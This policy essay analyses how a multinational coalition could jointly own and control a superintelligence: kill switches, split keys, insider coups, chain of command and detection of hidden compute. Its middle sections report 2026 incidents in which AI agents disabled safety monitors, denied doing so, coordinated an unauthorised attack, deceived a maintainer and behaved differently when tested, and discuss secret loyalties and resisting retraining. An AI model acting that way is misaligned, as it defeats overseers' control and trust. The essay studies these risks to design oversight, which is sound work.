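The Intelsat for AGI plan gives the leaders of all nine founders kill switches for the data centres but doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone. Suppose it could, and that each founder had an independent 2% chance each year of stopping the system wrongly, either by mistake or to force a concession. The chance of at least one wrongful stop would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17% a year, which is roughly one every six years.

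Requiring two founders to act together would lower the chance to 1.3%, even if their mistakes only had to happen in the same year. The coalition would lose little protection by doing this, because an American seizure would alarm all eight other founders.

Restarting might be harder than stopping. A machine that loses power also loses the decrypted weights in its memory. If the members had to unlock the weights again, any four founders could keep the system off by withholding their shares. That would be reasonable after a real seizure, but after one government's false alarm, it could lead to a long dispute about an unrelated issue.

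The greater weakness is that the host controls the building. It could cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal, or disable the switch before anyone noticed. An approval that expires is harder to defeat this way, because the machines stop unless it is renewed. But if approvals lasted three months, a host could seize the site just after a renewal and have nearly three months to use the system or remove the locks. Hourly approvals would give the host much less time, but an ordinary network failure could shut everything down. For the most powerful systems, a day might be a workable compromise if the site had several independent connections to the members' capitals.

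Shutting down the machines also wouldn't stop copies of the model that had already been taken. Two terabytes can leave a building within minutes, so the system would have to detect a break-in and shut down automatically, without waiting for nine leaders to discuss it. Guards from several countries could raise the alarm and slow an intruder down, but they couldn't hold a data centre against the host's army. The other members would ultimately have to rely on threats from outside, such as withholding chips or attacking the site. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* includes such threats in its design, which would let states use collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervene alone against dangerous activity.

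### NATO's dual keys and the Multilateral Force

Governments have shared control of decisive weapons before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American Thor nuclear missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other. Italy and Turkey hosted American Jupiter missiles on similar terms.

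The arrangement gave the hosts a veto over launches but little say over anything else. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, without consulting the Turkish government. An AI coalition could have the same problem if its members had keys to start the system but the United States could withdraw it.

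American custody of the warheads was also weaker in practice than on paper. Members of Congress who inspected NATO bases in late 1960 worried that it had become fictional. At one base, a single young American sentry guarded allied aircraft that stood ready with American bombs loaded. Anyone who got hold of a physical key could also use it. President and the Bomb's *Atomic stockpiles memorandum* describes State Department officials' interest in an electronic lock that someone, possibly the president, could release remotely, though they thought the technology was some years off. In 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

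The locks on nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for encrypted weights, since a thief can't use either the weapon or the weights without a code. But a nuclear weapon stays locked unless someone is about to use it, while a superintelligence that does useful work would be unlocked almost all the time.

The Multilateral Force was a more ambitious attempt at joint ownership. In the early 1960s the United States proposed that NATO members own a fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles. Sailors from several countries would serve on each ship, which would make it hard for any one government to seize it. The US Navy tried a mixed crew on a destroyer in 1964 and 1965, and it worked reasonably well.

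The plan failed for political reasons. The United States intended to keep a veto over firing the missiles, so its allies would have paid for weapons they couldn't use without American consent. France refused to take part and Britain was unenthusiastic. The Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons, and this objection complicated talks on a non-proliferation treaty. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and NATO later settled for a committee in which allies discuss nuclear planning.

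An AI coalition could copy the Multilateral Force's mixed crews by placing operators and guards from several members in every data centre. These staff would be more vulnerable than the sailors, because a data centre cannot leave the host's territory as a ship can. The allies' objection to the American veto would also apply to an Intelsat for AGI. However, its members would get services and profits every day, while the Multilateral Force offered only a share in deterrence.

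### Do more members mean more leaks?

Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of involving more countries. The size of that drawback depends on what each member holds. Suppose each of nine members has a 3% chance a year of losing its secrets to a spy, independently of the others. If all nine had readable copies of the weights, the chance of the weights leaking would be about 24% a year. If each had only a share of the decryption key and a thief needed six shares, the chance would be less than one in ten million a year.

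That second figure greatly understates the total risk, because a sensible thief would ignore the shares and attack a data centre where the model is running. But it shows that a coalition can add members without adding many places from which to steal the weights. The coalition could admit a tenth country and give it a share of the key without building a data centre there. Members should also replace their shares regularly, so that a spy can't collect six over many years.

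Know-how is different because nobody can divide it into shares that are meaningless on their own. The engineers need to understand the methods they use, and each additional nationality among them gives another intelligence service a way to learn those methods. The physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the wartime atomic bomb project as part of the British team and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The Americans Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed secrets to the Soviets, so a purely American project would have leaked too. Adding a country also gives its government less reason to steal, since it already receives the benefits. For a small group of allies, the extra risk is probably acceptable if only a few people from each country learn the training methods.

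### Seizure from inside

A group inside the project could take control without crossing a border or stealing anything. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone building the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Senior officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into computers.

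These dangers reinforce one another. According to an online summary of *AI-enabled coups*, a chief executive could use exclusive access to advanced AI to install secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. The summary adds that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The risk is greatest when one project is far ahead of everyone else, which is the position a coalition seeking a monopoly wants to reach.

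Sharing the key among governments does little to stop a director from misusing the model, because the governments will already have unlocked it for ordinary work and the director needs only the authority to give it instructions. The coalition would therefore have to share control over the model's use as well. It could require two operators from different countries to approve any command that changes the model or switches off a safeguard, and it could send every member a record of these commands that the project's managers can't alter.

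A two-person rule protects well against one dishonest employee. If one operator in a hundred would join a plot, a random pair would both join one time in ten thousand. Plotters choose their partners, however, so the project should assign pairs at random and change them often. The rule would also fail if the director and the host government acted together. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, American companies could build the system and the United States could win most votes, so a president and a chief executive might need few other people to join them.

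*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for handling internal power grabs and stolen weights, and separate the people who monitor risks from those who manage them. In an international project, the monitors should also report directly to the member governments. Otherwise, a director who controlled their pay and access could keep them from raising the alarm.

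Davidson and colleagues also recommend testing systems for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the best ones, so that no single faction has sole access to superhuman advice. A coalition could do this by giving each founder separate access to the most capable model. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which a monopoly would make impossible. If every founder used a copy of the same model, any secret loyalty in that model would be in every copy.

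The coalition would depend heavily on its auditors. They would need to examine the readable weights and the training process in detail, and each additional team would add people who could leak what they saw. The coalition should probably accept that risk, because a rival system running on stolen weights would be less dangerous than a faction controlling the coalition's own system through a loyalty hidden in the model.

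## Whose instructions the system would follow

Whoever holds the weights and the computers can switch a superintelligence on. Its behaviour then depends on its training and the instructions it receives, so the coalition's members also need a way to make it carry out what they vote for. The board would agree on a model specification, developers would train the system to follow it, and testers would check whether it does. The board would then send the system instructions in a form it can authenticate. Any of these steps can fail without the member governments noticing.

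### From a vote to the system's conduct

Governments would have to negotiate the specification much as they negotiate a treaty. Under Forethought's draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI, for example, members might require that the system not be loyal to any single country or person. Setting such limits counts as a major decision under the treaty, but the United States could settle the rest of the specification alone, including how to interpret unclear passages.

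Under the draft, the members promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Suppose the members write this promise into the specification, and the system then finds a way to disable a foreign data centre remotely without hurting anyone. Governments would disagree about whether using it was a violation, and an ordinary vote would let the United States decide.

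Diplomats often settle disagreements with wording that each side can read differently. The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242 calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the 1967 war. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which can mean all of them, and governments have argued over this ever since. A specification leaves less room for ambiguity, because developers have to turn each phrase into training examples with better and worse answers. If the members don't settle what a phrase means, the developers' employees will, and the members may never learn which meaning the employees chose. The board should therefore negotiate over worked cases as well as principles.

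During training, developers reward the system for answers that fit the specification. The system may instead learn a habit that produces the same answers in training but different ones later. If most of the people grading its answers are American, for example, it could learn to resolve unclear cases as an American official would, a loyalty to one country that nobody had planned. A deliberate secret loyalty would be harder to find, since whoever planted it would try to hide it from tests.

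*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests for misconduct as still at an early stage. Testers have to work out both what a model can do and whether it will misbehave when it gets the opportunity. If a hidden loyalty affects the system's conduct in one situation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

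Once the system is in use, a digital signature can prove that an order came from the board, and the members could split the signing key as they would the key to the weights. But the signature proves only that enough members approved the wording, and the system could still misinterpret it. In October 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, applied the instruction to safety notifications too and suppressed all automatic security alerts. Another agent removed a safety monitor while copying some code and later wrongly denied it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*, the company has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to look for reasons to avoid monitoring. A board of governments would issue much broader orders, which would leave more room for convenient interpretations.

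### A committee as master

A committee's majority votes can contradict one another even when each member's preferences are consistent, as the French philosopher Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three equally powerful blocs must decide whether the system should work first on medicine, energy or defence. One bloc ranks them in that order. Another prefers energy, then defence, then medicine, and the last prefers defence, then medicine, then energy. Two blocs prefer medicine to energy, two prefer energy to defence, and two prefer defence to medicine. A system instructed to follow the majority's preference would have no first choice to act on, because a majority prefers something else to each option.

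If the blocs vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the result. A board that let the system draft its agenda would give it that choice, without anyone breaking a rule. An Intelsat for AGI would avoid this problem on ordinary questions, but only because the American ranking would always prevail.

A member can also bypass the board. A president whose soldiers are already inside the data centre might give the system orders without a vote. Those orders would lack the board's signature, so a system loyal to the board could refuse them and alert the other members.

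Amendments create a different difficulty because the board can change the text in an afternoon, but developers may need weeks to retrain and retest the system. In the meantime, the board has to either stop the old version or let it keep following rules that the members have repealed. The members also have to be sure that the system won't defend its old specification. If training has given it a strong attachment to its rules, it might treat a lawful amendment as an attack on them.

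The board can't vote on every action of a system that works much faster than people do, so it would have to give standing orders, and some events would fall outside them. If the system then did what it predicted the board would want, the members' control would depend on how accurate its predictions were. A safer rule would allow only emergency actions that the members could later reverse. But some dangers, such as a thief copying the weights, may require an irreversible response within minutes.

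### How AI companies rank authorities

The leading companies already publish specifications that rank whose instructions take priority. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command that starts with root rules, which no instruction can override. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Default guidelines come last, and any of these parties can change them.

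Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to generally trust the company most, then the businesses that use Claude in their products, then those businesses' users. But it asks Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic, including requests to help someone seize power illegitimately, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company.

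A coalition could put its board in the company's place. It would then need clearer rules for what counts as the board's decision, because nine governments disagree more often and more publicly than one company's managers. It could start from Anthropic's document, which gives the final say on safety to the company's official decision-making processes rather than to any executive acting alone. Under that document, if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, or resist retraining or being shut down.

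This rule would suit a coalition whose host country had seized a data centre, because the system would stop working for the host. But the host could then retrain it to be more obedient, and the system wouldn't resist. Refusal would only delay the host, which is useful if the other members can cut off its chips or attack the site before the retraining ends. A system could instead resist retraining whenever it judged the people controlling it to be illegitimate, but if it judged wrongly, nobody could correct it. As long as nobody can check such judgements reliably, a system that doesn't resist is the better choice.

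### The board, the law or the treaty

The simplest rule is to make the system obey whatever the board decides. The members could correct their mistakes by voting again, and would not have to foresee every danger. But the system would also carry out an order to rig one member's elections or disarm another's army, if the order had enough votes. This is a serious weakness when one member holds 52% of the votes.

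The coalition could also make the system obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, warns of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the people they serve whenever doing so was advantageous. It argues that developers should design agents to refuse to violate a core set of laws, whoever gives the order. This works best inside one country with independent courts. A coalition's system would operate in at least nine legal systems, and international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. A government could also change its own law to make an illegal order legal. The members could instead use fixed rules, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. These are harder to manipulate, but a long list of them would keep the system bound to the judgement of the people who wrote it, even after circumstances had changed.

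A narrower option is for the system to obey the board except when an order would breach the founding treaty. Many breaches would be procedural, such as a major decision made without the consent of six founders. Ordinary software can count signatures, so the members wouldn't have to trust the superintelligence to do it. It is harder to judge whether an order breaches the treaty's substance, for example by violating a member's sovereignty. If the system decided this itself, it would be acting as a constitutional court that nobody could overrule. A panel of judges from several countries could decide instead, and the system would wait for their ruling before acting.

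Refusal on these terms seems the best of the three options, provided that the system only declines to act and never enforces the treaty against a member on its own initiative. A wrongful refusal might do harm in an emergency, but the judges could reverse it within days, whereas the other members might never recover if the system obeyed an order to disarm them. National laws could still govern what ordinary users may ask for.

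### Could the members judge a system that advises them?

The members would probably consult the system about the coalition's own affairs, including how to control the system itself. Forethought's note on world government recommends temporary rules partly because people will design better permanent ones after more thought and with the help of AGI and superintelligence.

AI models are already better than skilled humans at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the main experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something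 non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
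| Ordinary people | 4.7 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

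The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

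Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24–34% after talking to humans. In an Intelsat for AGI, four founders can block a major decision. If each had an independent 48% chance of changing its position after the system argued the other side, there would be a 93% chance that at least one would. Government representatives should be harder to persuade than online volunteers, because they have expert staff and instructions from their governments. But the system could also advise those staff and governments, and could do so for far longer than 14 minutes.

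The results suggest that the board could partly protect itself by limiting the length of the system's advice and giving officials time to check its claims before a vote. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Delaying votes for months would be impractical during an intelligence explosion, however, and the board might need advice every day. Even if the messages were short, the members might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence's plan was sound. The board should at least not rely on the system's advice when voting on the system's own specification, monitoring or shutdown.

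### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

These rules matter only if the system follows them, and in 2026 several advanced models acted against their developers' wishes. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI evaluation non-profit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and some 700 joined the attack.

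Some of the agents had in effect begun to follow a different authority. One wrote "We should obey collective" and, after some delay, apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task (Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)). OpenAI acknowledged that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and said the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

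The investigation also shows the risk of using one AI to check another. METR's team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because there was far too much material to read by hand. The team saw no case of the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also limited the investigation to one week of a two-month incident, and a coalition's inspectors would need wider access.

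The British institute had a similar incident in July. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project and deceive its maintainer, who caught the attempt. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off some safeguards and not told them to leave outsiders alone, so the result is a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

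The institute later replayed the situation in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Six of the seven models they tested showed some gap between their answers and their behaviour. A coalition's board that questioned its system about the treaty could therefore get perfect answers and learn little about what the system would do during a difficult task.

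Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in only 0–13%, so capable models don't inevitably behave this way. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked in the institute's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

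*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study of four models by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research while working as a coding assistant. That is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to help with alignment, but the study covers one kind of misconduct in less capable systems.

Testers could rely less on a model's behaviour if they could read what happens inside it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers are now putting more effort into this because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only its text may therefore miss more. Anthropic monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into words, but Lindsey cautions that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be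 a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from its goal of explaining neural networks completely, as Google DeepMind's team did a year before (Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). So a coalition can't yet inspect a model to confirm that it is loyal to the board.

### Could anyone control a superintelligence?

Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that nobody could command a superintelligence, so the question of who should has no good answer. Developers train a model until its behaviour looks right instead of writing its goals into it, and many different sets of goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that becomes much more capable may then pursue its goals in ways its developers never saw. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they may not get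 a second attempt if a superintelligence escapes control.

ControlAI's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, isn't sure another warning will come in time. According to Mother Jones, she wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack on Hugging Face felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

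People who expect to solve alignment reply that it can be done in stages. Developers could make a moderately capable system trustworthy, use it to do alignment research faster than people can, and then have it help align its successor. OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2023 but dissolved the team responsible the following year. The plan is appealing because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but alignment is unusually hard to check. A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, but there is no such procedure for confirming that a new training method will still work on a system more capable than any yet tested.

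Others rely on combining many imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. If five safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous systems and fail independently, only one dangerous system in 100,000 gets past them all. But if one dangerous system in 20 can recognise when people are testing it, and this defeats all five safeguards, about 5% get past, however well the safeguards work on the rest. The incidents of 2026 make such shared failures look quite plausible.

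Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that competence and care may be enough if alignment problems are hard but within reach of Anthropic's methods, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has delayed the development of new models by six weeks and says the company will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The company has also moved dozens of employees to safety and alignment work, with more than 100 to follow. A coalition with a monopoly could delay development for much longer. That extra time is the strongest reason to expect joint ownership to make the system more likely to obey, though it helps only if more time can solve alignment.

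The present evidence gives a coalition no grounds for assuming that its superintelligence will obey. It does not prove MIRI right either, since today's models usually follow their instructions and some of the failures came from badly designed tests. Forethought's draft treaty defines a safe model as one that has been extensively tested to minimise the risk of losing control, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It also requires a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models, which needs two thirds of the votes. The founders should agree on that policy before the first large training run, because otherwise governments that have already paid for the next model would be deciding how much risk to accept. The policy should require evidence of obedience from situations where the system can't tell it is being tested, and training should stop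 if the developers can't provide it.

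## Finding and stopping rival projects

A coalition that pauses training because its system looks unsafe gains little if someone else builds a superintelligence in the meantime. The coalition has to find any project that could succeed, including a secret one run by a member, and be able to stop it. Most proposals focus on chips. A large training run needs thousands of them, and somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool every one.

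### What the rules would forbid

The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement, because nobody can recall weights that companies have already published. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, but a developer who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only training methods from an approved list. The coalition's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

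Forethought's draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI sets a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the MIRI ban's. Members may cross it with the body's permission, under oversight meant to ensure that the new model can't do much to automate AI research. The body can change the threshold as methods improve.

The threshold largely determines how small a hidden site the coalition has to find. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each limit. Cluster sizes are in H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022). The table assumes, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic.

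| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |

To enforce the MIRI ban, the coalition would have to find clusters of about a hundred chips. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP instead, it could for now ignore almost any site with fewer than 10,000 chips, but anyone could train a model without permission using up to 250 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

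### Locating the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones, because only a few factories can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, and only three companies make the special memory these chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this would work today, because nobody could build a secret factory for such chips and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

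The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Gathered in one place, a million chips as powerful as the H100 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

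Satellites can find large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on a much larger building. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. A government might manage to hide a site with 10,000 chips or more, though Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

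*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to train one model together. Future chips could help by proving where they are. If a chip answers a signal from a trusted server within a millisecond, it must be within 150 kilometres of that server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. However, a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could use another machine to answer in its place.

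### Registering and watching data centres

Under the MIRI agreement, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Companies could keep their chips, but small clusters might have to move into larger monitored buildings.

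Inspectors then have to check what the registered chips are doing. They can already do this by working on site with cameras and access to the machines, and they can switch off any chips they can't check. But companies would have to show trade secrets to foreign inspectors, and armed forces would object to having them in military data centres, so researchers are looking for methods that reveal less.

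Compute accounting is one way to check for forbidden training runs. The operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the declarations are false, rerunning 300 jobs gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The operator must also show that its chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden training run. Governments would first have to build the trusted computers, which would need protection against tampering by either side.

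Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips, allowing fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve users, because a model answering a question sends little text outside the group of chips that runs it. But they would be inefficient for large training runs, in which chips exchange enormous numbers of updates. The restriction needs only small changes to existing equipment, but training methods that exchange less data could defeat it.

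Power use can also reveal training. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, which makes their power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm, which could expose an operator who falsely claims only to be running finished models. Over a long training run, the test caught most cheating within a day. It did less well when the operator varied the amount of real work in each step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprint with the operator's declarations.

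All these methods need to work against people who try to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

### Surprise inspections

If a government suspects an unregistered site, the MIRI agreement would require the host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. In the meantime, officials from other countries may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, so they would be hard to remove unseen in a day. But the operator could copy out a finished model and erase the records within minutes. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year and could reject individual inspectors, and the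 American and Chinese vetoes would also apply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends the inspectors. Its executive council of 41 governments can stop an inspection only if three quarters of them agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. In a coalition of nine, three quarters would mean seven votes, so every uninvolved member would have to vote to stop the inspection.

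No government used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand an inspection of a suspected site in the convention's first 28 years, although members often accused one another of violations. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could face a similar demand in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. Routine inspections have achieved much more, including confirming the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members declared.

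A coalition could inspect some sites at random to avoid having to accuse anyone. That would work well for registered data centres but poorly for hidden ones. If one of 1,000 possible buildings contained a secret cluster, 20 random inspections would have a 2% chance of finding it, so inspectors would need a tip.

### Whistleblowers and spies

The tip might come from someone inside the project. The MIRI agreement protects employees, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with their families. It cancels secrecy contracts that would prevent them from reporting, and requires members to offer asylum and safe travel. Reporting can be dangerous. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him.

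Whistleblowers are most likely to expose large projects. If 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is under 10%. The real chances may be lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and keep most of them ignorant of the project's purpose. AI also reduces the number of people a secret project needs, which could weaken whistleblowing just as the projects become more dangerous.

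Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and follow chip purchases without the host country's permission. The MIRI agreement relies heavily on such agencies. Its technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, which use it in their own investigations. Smaller members would often have to trust the great powers' reports of what they had found. That would be awkward for the founders of an Intelsat for AGI, because the country they most need to watch also has the best intelligence.

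### Which checks work now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and could begin with little preparation. The other three use security features in AI chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

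| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras at registered sites | Possible now | Needs the host's cooperation |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Possible now with the makers' cooperation | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite searches | Work for most sites above about 10,000 H100s | Miss small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possible now | Results depend on loyalty and luck |
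| Cable taps, power sensors and reruns of declared jobs | Under development | Little testing against determined cheats |
| Computation meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Older chips and tampering |

A coalition that started today would therefore depend on inspectors and spies for several years. That might be enough to enforce a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, which only very large sites can reach quickly. It would be much less reliable for enforcing the MIRI limit of 16 chips.

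### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within about six years to exclude models of the same ability.

The cost of using AI has been falling faster still. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that reaching a given benchmark score becomes about 13 times cheaper each year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Because these figures are for using models, not training them, and also reflect cheaper chips, the computation needed for training may fall more slowly. The table shows both rates for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s trying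 to match a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP.

| Years from now | If training needs fall 3-fold a year | If they fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 days |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 13 hours |

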